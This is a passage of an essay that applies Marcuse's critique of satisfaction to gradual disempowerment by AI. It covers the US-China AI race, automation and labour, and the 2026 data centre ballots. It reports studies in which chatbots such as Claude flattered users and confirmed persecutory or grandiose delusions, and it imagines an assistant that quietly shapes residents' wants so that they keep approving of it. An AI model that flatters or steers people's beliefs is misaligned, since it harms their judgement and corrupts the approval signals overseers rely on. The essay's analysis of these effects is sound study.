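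The objection seems right about the people at the top. Whoever owns the contractor will probably make sure to keep control of it. In that case humanity has not lost power to machines, because a few people have gained the power the residents lost. Kulveit and colleagues would have to give up some of their conclusion, but the residents would be no better off. In Marcuse's sense they are dominated either way. Advisers would help them more if the law gave everybody a good one and limited what the contractor's adviser could do.

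Even then, the advisers would be carrying out their clients' wishes, and the objection takes those wishes as given. A resident who asks her adviser every morning what to make of the news, and every evening what to say to her sister, will get some of her wishes from the adviser.

### Why approval is poor evidence of control

Marcuse adds something definite to Kulveit and colleagues' account of alignment. They define alignment as the degree to which a society or an AI system "satisfies what humans want". In a footnote on culture, they grant that what people want is largely a product of their culture. They also expect AI to produce and select more and more of that culture. If all three statements hold, institutions can improve alignment by giving people more of what they want, or AI can improve it by leading people to want what the institutions already provide.

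In the town, the assistant might often suggest asking for better street lights, which are cheap, and seldom mention land sales. Nobody has to have planned this. The contractor may have trained the assistant on which suggestions left residents satisfied, and requests for street lights nearly always did. After ten years, most residents want street lights and have excellent ones. By the paper's definition, the town is better aligned than ever, but its people have less influence over what happens there, which is how the same paper defines disempowerment.

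Kulveit and colleagues see part of the difficulty, and answer that we can still study how a culture affects people's welfare. That doesn't resolve the difficulty, because the residents may be doing very well. They lack control, which welfare does not measure.

Marcuse's premise is that satisfaction is no sign of freedom when the system has shaped people's wants. This also applies to the evidence that AI companies and governments would be most likely to offer to show that people have kept control. Approval surveys, usage figures, and ratings in which people pick the better of two answers all record whether people got what they wanted. To the extent that AI has shaped those wants, none of these measures can show that people have kept control. Developers also use such ratings to train their models, so a model can learn what people approve of while also influencing what they approve of.

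None of this shows that satisfied people have lost control, because residents who could still overrule the budget but didn't want to would give the same survey answers. Approval is also still good evidence about potholes, since people's dislike of potholes doesn't come from an AI. And nobody has to call the wish for street lights a false need, so the charge of paternalism does not arise.

The argument does need evidence that AI shapes what people think and want, and there is some. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model expressed opinions closer to the model's. But the participants wrote only a few sentences, so the result is weak evidence about influence over ten years, as in the street lights example.

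### What people liked in their chatbots

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary use. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' private messages. They were looking for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential", because a single conversation seldom shows what the person did next.

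Severe cases were rare. The most common were conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, at 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300. In many of these, Claude enthusiastically agreed that strangers were persecuting the user, or that the user was a prophet. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those on software. In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a partner or an employer and accepted the complete message it supplied.

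The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Where the harm seemed to have happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", gave much lower ratings than average. Ratings were higher than average when users had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, had ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator because of it. Most of these users still held the belief.

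Marcuse's premise would lead one to expect this difference. People who regretted a message still knew how they would normally have written and judged the conversation by that, while people who had adopted a false belief judged it by the belief. Approval was therefore highest among the people whose approval was the weakest evidence that the conversation had served them well. These people had changed their beliefs, though, whereas the town's residents had changed what they wanted. The closest case in the study is a user who adopts a moral judgement from Claude. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of this among the 1.5 million conversations, but they could confirm one only if the user complained about it in the same conversation, and a person who had fully adopted the judgement would have no reason to complain.

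The ratings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Only some users give them, and they apply to a whole conversation, so a frightened person who rated one highly may have been thanking Claude for its patience. The classifier came within one level of a human judge more than 95 per cent of the time, which is not very demanding on a four-level scale. The share of worrying conversations also rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. User approval also did not automatically make the training worse. One of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers gave disempowering answers neither much higher nor much lower scores when the researchers tested it on 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over.

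Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a different answer, which an experiment can test. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on flattery in which 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Compared with the other group, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The two groups described their chatbots as objective and fair about equally often.

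However, the experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one told to find participants in the wrong, not with a neutral adviser, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. Given that comparison, it is a little surprising that people preferred the flattering chatbot by so small a margin. The "dependence" in the title is also based on what people said they would do after one conversation. The study did not follow them for months to see whether they came to rely on the chatbot.

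The journal version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, adds an experiment in which 801 people read a reply to an imaginary quarrel. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Flattery made both groups surer that they were right, with no significant difference between them. So people do not seem especially susceptible to flattery from AI, but they may get more of it from AI than from other people. The 11 AI models the researchers tested endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On posts where an online forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the figures may not describe the models people use now.

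### From one user to a whole town

Together the studies suggest that a good rating is weak evidence that a conversation left someone's judgement intact. They do not show whether societies are losing control of their institutions, and Sharma and colleagues say that this could happen with or without the effects they measured. The imaginary town's council lost control of its budget without anyone having to believe anything false, and the planning officer could have had excellent judgement throughout. Conversely, a town where half the residents let a chatbot write their love letters might still be able to vote out its council.

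The low rates are therefore less reassuring than they look, though they aren't alarming either. The effect on a society depends partly on whether people's errors point the same way. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on the playing field, with 5,050 for keeping it and 4,950 for selling. If thousands of different friends and newspapers each give some voters bad advice, the mistakes will largely cancel out. If one assistant advises everybody and tilts slightly toward selling, changing 51 votes, about half of one per cent, is enough to reverse the result. A study of severe cases would probably miss all 51. But neither study measured whether chatbots push large numbers of people in the same direction on public questions, so this is only a possibility.

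Sharma and colleagues suggest another link, through work. Before AI replaces people outright, people who use it heavily will compete with people who don't. If the heavy users are faster but let the AI make most of the judgements, their work could crowd out work that expresses what people value, even if every client is pleased. To test this, researchers would have to compare what the two groups produce, as well as how satisfied they are.

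### A test that satisfied people cannot pass by being satisfied

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI, the share of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of laws. These figures would measure how much people had delegated rather than how much control they had lost, because a town can let a machine write its entire budget and still reject it. They also suggest measuring how well democratic procedures influence outcomes, which comes closer to measuring control, but they do not explain how to do it.

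Control depends on what would happen if people wanted something other than what the system recommends, so a measure of control has to find cases in which they do. The town could draw fifty residents by lot and ask them to review twenty of the council's decisions each year, using evidence from people the contractor does not pay. They would write down what they wanted before seeing the system's recommendations. Suppose they disagreed with the system on six decisions and the council sided with them. If the town carried out five of their six choices within a year, the residents would have a good deal of control. If it carried out none, because the contract forbade it or nobody could rework the figures, they would have very little, whatever the approval surveys found.

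If the fifty agreed with the system every time, it might be serving them well, or it might have taught them to agree. The council could then order something harmless that the system advised against, such as closing the high street to cars on Sundays, and see whether it happened and what problems followed. It could also ask some randomly chosen residents to do without the assistant for six months and compare their requests with everybody else's. Finding no difference would prove little, because these residents would still live among neighbours who used it. But if they stopped asking about street lights and started asking about land, that would be strong evidence that the assistant had been shaping what people wanted.

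Closing a street on Sundays would not show whether the council could dismiss the contractor. To find out, the council would need its own staff or another firm to take over one department, perhaps building permits, for a few months every few years. This would be slower and more expensive than leaving the system to run, and a council whose residents were satisfied would find the extra expense hard to justify.

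## Automation and whether the comfort would last

Marcuse hoped that machines would take over almost all necessary work. He thought that machinery already ruled people's lives, but he believed that partial automation caused much of the harm and that full automation could end it. In *The Closing of the Political Universe*, he lists automation among the few tendencies that might break the containment he describes.

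### Marx's supervisor

Marcuse takes the idea from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. No complete English translation existed until 1973, so Marcuse translated a long passage himself.

The passage depends on Marx's theory of profit. If a worker makes goods worth her day's wage in four hours and her employer has her work for eight, the employer keeps what she makes in the other four. Marx thought that all profit ultimately came from such unpaid hours. He also thought that goods exchanged roughly according to the labour time needed to make them.

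Marx then imagines industry advancing until output depends on machines, and the science behind them, and hardly at all on how long anyone works. The worker stands beside the process as its "supervisor and regulator", and the main source of wealth is what the whole society knows. Labour time no longer measures wealth, just as counting the people in a power station's control room wouldn't measure its output. Profit from other people's hours becomes a "miserable basis" for production, and production for exchange collapses.

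Marcuse saw an early sign of this in the sociologist Daniel Bell's argument that modern industry began when employers learned to measure work, and that automation would end the measuring. Taylor's assistants could count the iron that one man loaded, but nobody can tell how much petrol a refinery operator makes by watching the dials, so there is little reason to pay him by the piece or even by the hour.

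Marcuse inferred that complete automation would free people by "cutting the chain that ties the individual to the machinery". They would live mainly in their free time and decide, alone and together, what to do with themselves. He was still considering the idea in 1965. According to *All work and no play?* (Noonan, 2020), his farewell address at Brandeis that year was an extended reflection on a passage from the *Grundrisse*.

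The weak step is from the end of labour time to the end of capitalism. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and people earn roughly what it would cost to have a computer do their work, which can be more than they earned before. But capitalism doesn't collapse, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the computers. A Marxist could rightly object that Restrepo assumes private property survives, but Marx's passage doesn't show that it wouldn't.

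### Fewer workers, less power

Marcuse writes that organised labour "rightly opposes automation without compensating employment". He thought this resistance might weaken Western firms against their competitors and bring on a long depression, which would revive class conflict. He also thought the Soviet government, with its total control of the economy, could automate faster once its technology was good enough, and that the West would then have to speed up too, over its workers' objections.

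The Soviet Union never took the lead in automation. Its managers kept spare workers on hand to meet output targets, and by the 1980s the robots that worried American manufacturers were Japanese. But Marcuse undermines his hopes more in the same passage, where he says that as machines do more of the work, the smaller share left to people means "a decline in political power of the opposition".

Suppose a factory that needed 1,000 people for forty hours a week now needs only a tenth of the labour. The owners can cut everyone's week to four hours on full pay, or they can dismiss 900 people. They will probably choose the dismissals unless someone can stop them, and the workers were best able to do that when the factory needed all of them.

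Workers' power depends on how hard they are to replace as well as on their numbers, so 100 irreplaceable technicians may stop a plant more easily than 1,000 labourers. But workers can be easier to replace than they seem. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most flights going with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work.

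Marcuse's argument therefore requires workers to claim their free time before automation is complete, while production still depends on them. Yet he also argues that comfort ties them to the system during this period. The growing number of office workers might have helped, but he thought they were unlikely to become radical.

### Dunayevskaya and the Detroit car workers

The American Marxist Raya Dunayevskaya thought Marcuse was listening to the wrong people. Anderson (1989), in *Marxist Humanism*, published some of their letters. In August 1960 Marcuse asked her for American studies of automation and workers' attitudes, and was especially interested in evidence that workers in the most modern plants had come to approve of how their work was organised. She recommended a special issue of her newspaper, *News & Letters*, by its editor Charles Denby, a black car worker in Detroit.

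*Workers Battle Automation* (Denby, 1960) describes Chrysler after it brought in automated machinery in 1956. One department needed 950 men on a shift to build the 1955 model, but only 450 to build the 1958 model, and the smaller crew produced more. The time-study man, who used to come once a year, now came forty times a day. Some machines were so large that their operators could see only the workers beside them, and one man said he liked the worst job in the shop because it gave him someone to talk to. Another man's working week had shrunk three years in a row, and in 1959 he earned $4,000 to support a family of five.

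Marcuse read the issue at once and replied, "I agree with practically everything that is said there". But he thought the workers were attacking only partial automation, and that complete automation would abolish the jobs they were describing. Employers held it back for fear of lower profits and government control, and workers did so for fear of unemployment. He thought this delay was saving capitalism.

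Marcuse was just as firm with Angela Terrano, a worker in Dunayevskaya's group who rejected automation and wanted work in a new society to be bound up with the rest of life. He answered that this would be possible only after machines had taken over all necessary production. According to *An 'Impulse Towards Freedom'*, Denby thought workers could make good use of automation if they abolished capitalism, controlled production themselves and shortened the working day.

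In his reply, Marcuse answered the complaints about machines but did not address what Denby had written about resistance. Denby described miners who refused their union president's order to return to work in 1950. He also described unofficial strikes by Ford workers, which the head of their union, Walter Reuther, would not support because the workers "must not fight progress". Marcuse did cite Denby's pamphlet in his book, in a note on faster work and isolation. In her 1964 review, *Reason and Revolution vs Conformism and Technology*, Dunayevskaya complained that he had left out the pamphlet's central point, the division between union members and their leaders, and had relied on studies that found workers eager to cooperate.

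This is a fair criticism. Marcuse claimed that the system had absorbed workers' opposition, and men who strike against their own union's contract have clearly not been absorbed. It does not follow that most workers were like them, because Denby edited a revolutionary newspaper and chose whom to quote. In a letter reprinted in *Dialectical Tensions* (Brincat and Gerber, 2016), Dunayevskaya told Marcuse that prosperity had changed only some workers and that "a part is not the whole", but the strikers were also only some of the workers.

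Green, in *Technology, Labor, and the Transcendence of Capital*, takes Dunayevskaya's side and adds a simpler objection. Under capitalism, a worker freed from labor by a machine is unemployed and cannot afford what the machine makes. J. Jesse Ramirez, commenting on the essay, replies that Marcuse never expected automation to liberate anyone without a revolution. That clears Marcuse of a naive faith in machines, but workers replaced before the revolution would still be unemployed.

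### If the economy needs neither workers nor buyers

Green's unemployed worker also shows the main difference between Marcuse's society and one that AI might run. Marcuse's apparatus depends on people's work and spending, so he says it must create both the need to buy the goods and "the desire to work for their production and promotion". In effect, it has to pay for people's comfort to keep running. If AI systems did the work and people's spending no longer mattered much, whoever controlled the economy could stop paying for that comfort.

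Losing paid work would also change who gets the income. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out, everyone has a brain and nobody can accumulate brains, so the ability to work is spread across the population. If machines replace workers, income moves from labour, which nearly everyone can supply, to capital, most of which belongs to a small number of people.

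*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that firms would keep people comfortable in order to keep them as customers. Suppose ten firms sell to the same public, and one of them replaces a worker with a machine. The worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms £20,000 in profit, but only £2,000 of that falls on the firm that dismissed her. If the machine saves that firm £5,000, it gains £3,000 by dismissing her, although the ten firms together lose £15,000. Every firm has the same incentive, so they all end up with poorer customers than they would like. In the paper's model, giving workers a share of the profits reduces the problem but does not remove it unless the workers spend all of that income on the same firms' goods. Firms' need for buyers would therefore protect people mainly if a government acted on behalf of all the firms at once.

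### When people are still needed

For Marcuse's reasons, comfort is fairly stable as long as employers and governments need most people. This holds for people as a group. Chrysler still needed car workers in 1958, but that didn't help the 500 men no longer employed in Denby's old department.

The comfort also need not be generous. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an elite gives everyone else just enough to prevent a revolt. If people expect a revolt to leave them with an income of 40, the elite lets them have 40, and nobody revolts. Their power to revolt secures them this income, though their quiet might make them look powerless to an observer, as Marcuse's contented workers did to him. If the elite then acquired automated police, and people expected a revolt to leave them with only 10, the elite could cut their income to 10.

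### When people have only votes and property

People might still live well on what they owned, and vote to protect it, even if the economy no longer needed their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway is encouraging, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

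Japan's samurai are a less reassuring example. They were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends, and in 1873 the government began conscripting an army of commoners. Three years later it made the samurai exchange their stipends for bonds, which soon lost much of their value to inflation. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them. The samurai's income had depended on a promise from a government that no longer needed them, and they had no votes to enforce it.

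A guaranteed income from the state would be a promise of the same kind. According to *Crisis without Collapse*, promises that an elite makes under a temporary threat are not believable once the threat has passed, unless institutions such as the vote and constitutional social rights secure them. Shares and land would be safer, since a government would have to seize them rather than simply stop paying. But by the Federal Reserve's figures, the poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of company shares, so most people would enter such an economy with a vote but very little property.

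Workers displaced by machines might not be content even if the payments arrived. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why benefits have failed to stop workers who lost out to technology from drifting towards populism, and suggests that work gives people more than wages, such as status and a sense of purpose. Marcuse's theory predicts that the benefits would keep them quiet. Comfort could last a long time for people who had votes and property, but only if courts and elections could still bind the machines' owners.

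### When people have neither

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots with legal rights become the main producers and consumers. Stock markets come to reflect industries in which robots serve other robots. People are a minority of voters, and only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots.

Everyone else would depend on goodwill, like the slave of Pettit's kindly master. If machines multiplied output a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would keep everybody at today's standard of living, so whoever controlled the rest might go on paying for generations. But the comfort would not be stable, because people could do nothing if the payments stopped or if someone wanted the land they lived on for another use. Marcuse's account gives no reason to expect the payments at all, since the apparatus he described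 provided comfort in return for people's work and purchases.

### Labour's share and hiring so far

The United States still needs its workers, but labour's share of national income has fallen since about 1970. According to *What is Work For?*, technological progress has reduced labour's share while capital's share grew.

Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 150 and pay from 60 to 75, labour's share drops from 60 per cent to 50, but workers earn a quarter more. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share was above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial economies it examined, so technology that lowered the share could raise wages. The paper adds that this could be politically dangerous if workers owned little of the capital.

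The share also doesn't measure how much the economy needs people. If every American employee stayed home tomorrow, nearly everything would stop, as it would have when their share was higher. The decline is also weak evidence about AI, because most of it came before the first chatbots went on sale. Economists have offered other explanations, including the growing market power of large firms.

The evidence on hiring bears more directly on AI, but a fall in hiring can have several causes at once.

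Job losses since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are hard to attribute to AI, because interest rates had been rising sharply since that spring and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing occupations deals with some of these problems. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. This makes it likely that AI has kept some young people from getting a first job, but it does not show how many jobs the whole economy has lost to AI. Such losses are also hard to resist, because someone who was never hired cannot go on strike and may not know which employer to blame.

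## The AI race and public opposition to AI as tests of the argument

Young people who never get a first job may not know which employer to blame, but they can still vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns restricted or banned the data centres that AI runs on. About two weeks later, the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and took opposite sides on how far governments should regulate AI. Marcuse's account bears on both events because he thought that rivalry between great powers helped rulers put off demands at home, and that rich societies absorbed opposition.

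### What would count for and against each claim

Anyone can make both claims fit the news afterwards, so the predictions should come first.

Marcuse claims that an outside threat also weakens opposition at home. If he is right, we should expect people who want AI slowed or regulated to drop that demand when they hear that China would pull ahead. We should also expect the parties to come to agree on AI because they agree on China, and leaders in both countries to be unenthusiastic about a deal that would slow both, even one they could verify. Frequent talk about China from officials would be weak evidence for his claim, because they would talk that way in an ordinary race too, and might be right to. It would count against him if voters heard the argument about China and still wanted limits, or if candidates who promised limits kept winning.

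Absorption happens only when people freely give up an unmet demand and settle for something narrower. A popular product or a company's concession is therefore not evidence of absorption unless somebody has dropped a demand.

### How each government uses the other

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan for AI, said that America had to win "just like we won the space race". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the administration's aim to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration then used the race to justify domestic policies, such as quicker permits for data centres and power lines. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies could not win if they had to follow burdensome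 rules. This order is the closest match to what Marcuse described, because officials were using a foreign rival to oppose demands that some Americans had already got their states to pass into law.

Trump went further in September 2026. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about giving up the American edge over China and said that winning the AI race would itself help to address the technology's risks. But the race probably increases those risks.

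Trump softened this stance after the midterm elections. In a television interview reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed willing to work with Democrats on them. But he objected to any rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position", and claimed that China had no such rules.

China does restrict AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Many of these rules protect the Communist Party from criticism more than they protect anyone from AI, but companies still have to obey them. The idea of a China without rules is a small example of Marcuse's point that the Enemy was not identical with the actual rival, and it makes a stronger case against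 American rules than the real China does.

Chinese leaders use the United States in a similar way. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software. That August the government set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. In October the party's Central Committee called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. These policies are easy to justify because American export controls do keep the best chips from Chinese companies. American leaders then cite China's progress as a reason to move faster. Marcuse described the same loop in the 1950s, when each bloc's preparations gave the other more grounds for its warnings.

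But the two leaders disagreed when they met. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In the invented payoffs for two rulers who profit from the Enemy, both turn down a treaty, whereas here Xi asked for cooperation and Trump opposed it.

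That is less of a problem for Marcuse than it looks, because Xi risks very little by asking as long as Trump refuses, and a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down. Trump's refusal isn't good evidence for Marcuse either. AI models are harder to monitor than missile silos, which show up in satellite photographs, because a company can copy a model onto a set of disks. So a president who cared nothing for domestic unity might still doubt that inspectors could catch a cheat. Nobody can tell whether the two governments would refuse a treaty with workable inspections until somebody offers them one.

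### Whether the rivalry unites the public

In Marcuse's account, the American parties first agreed about communism, and their agreement then spread to domestic policy. The parties now broadly agree about China. Joe Biden's administration introduced the main controls on advanced chips in 2022, and Donald Trump's kept many of them. But this agreement has not spread to AI policy.

The best recent poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Democrats and Republicans also agreed about keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differed over the importance of competing with other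 countries. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom they interviewed, rejected the reasoning "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

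Those questions let people favor everything at once. Other pollsters have made them choose, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But hardly anyone opposes being careful when the question mentions no downside. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports an April 2026 poll that did mention one. A majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter regulation even if it might cause the United States to lose its lead.

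A Politico poll from September 2026 is the most favourable to Marcuse. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. If half of all respondents rejected slowing down, at least 13 per cent thought both that AI might destroy humanity and that the country should not risk second place to prevent it. Some of these people may have reasoned that China would build the same dangerous systems anyway, which is a respectable argument but also the kind that would keep both countries racing.

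America's New Majority Project, a polling group associated with the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, came closest to measuring the Enemy's effect directly. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33 per cent, but half the voters still wanted limits.

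So the threat does persuade people, though in this poll it persuaded only a minority. The method probably exaggerates the effect, because people who have just considered one side's argument before hearing the same question again can guess which answer the pollster wants. But a survey takes a few minutes, and living with a threat for decades, as Americans did with the Soviet Union, could have a larger effect.

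Most Americans still want to be ahead of China in AI, though many of them care more about keeping AI under control. RAND found that a majority considered the lead crucial, and in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important.

Marcuse's theory suggests why this rivalry unites people less than the Cold War did. He thought Cold War unity had a material basis in the wages that missile orders paid. A data centre needs many workers during construction, but a finished one may employ only a few dozen or a few hundred, and people nearby worry about their electricity bills. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said that rural Texans saw the people closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers". Good Jobs First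 projects that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Many voters seem to see the AI race as something they pay for, which would explain the lack of unity even if Americans still worry about foreign threats.

The Chinese public is harder to judge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Chinese incomes have risen enormously alongside new technology within living memory, which would make almost anyone hopeful about AI, so the result need not show the contented population behind its government that a Marcusean might see. People in China also cannot organise an opposition party. The survey had no question about whether rivalry with the United States affected their answers.

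### A rival that is also a supplier

The Cold War blocs traded with each other, but American companies did not rely on Soviet computers. American companies now use Chinese AI models because the models are cheap and good, and because Chinese laboratories publish many of them for anyone to download. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In the other direction, Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers, provided the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

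Eisenhower probably would not have taken a commission on sales of missile parts to Moscow. Today's commercial ties with China weaken the Enemy as Marcuse described it, since a company that builds its product on a Chinese model has a reason to want good relations with China. Firms are therefore less united than officials suggest in their speeches. A chip maker wants to sell to China, a start-up wants to download Chinese models, and a laboratory that competes with those models may welcome restrictions on both the sales and the downloads.

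Sharing also gives governments a better excuse for speed. If Congress made American laboratories stop at some level of ability and a Chinese laboratory published a model above it, American firms could download that model. A ban on such downloads would be hard to enforce against anybody who already had a copy. An honest official therefore has grounds for saying that one country can't slow down alone. The same problem makes a joint agreement more valuable than a limit set by one country, but officials draw that conclusion much less often.

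### The data centre votes

The local votes of November 2026 seem at first to count against both of Marcuse's claims. Ten states held 41 local votes on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and the data centres' side won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Piqua and other places also banned data centres outright, while voters in Conneaut, Defiance and some other Ohio cities banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Eight more towns in Maine adopted bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

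Most of these people won by the criterion for absorption, because they asked for a ban or a limit and now have one. The residents of Piqua did much the same as the imaginary neighbours who could prove their vote was real by blocking a new furnace.

But it is less certain what the voters wanted. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions local control and the rapid expansion of AI as well as electricity. Someone who votes against a noisy building next door may have no objection to AI. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their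 community, and 56 per cent said that "AI and data centres" were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question asked about AI and data centres together, so the answers don't show which of the two mattered to voters.

If the voters cared only about water and bills, the votes are weak evidence of whether people want control over AI. They would still be evidence against absorption, because companies had been trying to meet the complaint about bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' prices. This promise was like the filter on the factory chimney, but offered in advance. Ten months later, voters in many towns still preferred no data centre, perhaps because they did not believe such promises, or because only one company had made the promise.

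Marcuse would have said that a town can refuse a data centre without changing the system behind it. A company that can't build in Granville, Ohio, can look for land in the next county, and Granville's residents will have gained no say over what AI does to their jobs. This objection weakens as more places refuse. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the governor of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, Ruddock reports, and Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If several large states refused at once, they would affect the speed of AI development, whether or not their voters intended this.

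The AI industry also tried to defeat its opponents rather than win them over. A network of campaign groups linked to Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on election races from South Carolina to Arizona but, according to Ruddock, achieved little. If the industry had already absorbed its critics, it would have had less reason to spend this money.

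One remark from the labour movement does fit Marcuse's account. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Liz Shuler, who leads the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, as saying "Data centers will be built". The remark recalls Walter Reuther telling car workers not to fight progress. If construction is inevitable, a union can bargain only over pay and conditions. But electricians and construction workers earn good wages on these sites, so Shuler may have been representing members who want the work. If those members never opposed the data centres, they have not given up a demand.

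### People who use AI and want it slowed

People have taken up AI products very quickly while telling pollsters that AI is moving too fast. The newest products are personal agents, which can send email and buy things for their owners. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

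Marcuse would probably have seen this as an example of comfort making people less likely to object. A person whose agent books the dentist and argues with the insurance company might be less inclined to ask who controls the agent. But people can easily open an account and forget about it, and they can use something while wanting rules for it, as most drivers want speed limits. Stewart regularly uses AI to create assignments and is angry that the government doesn't regulate the companies that make it.

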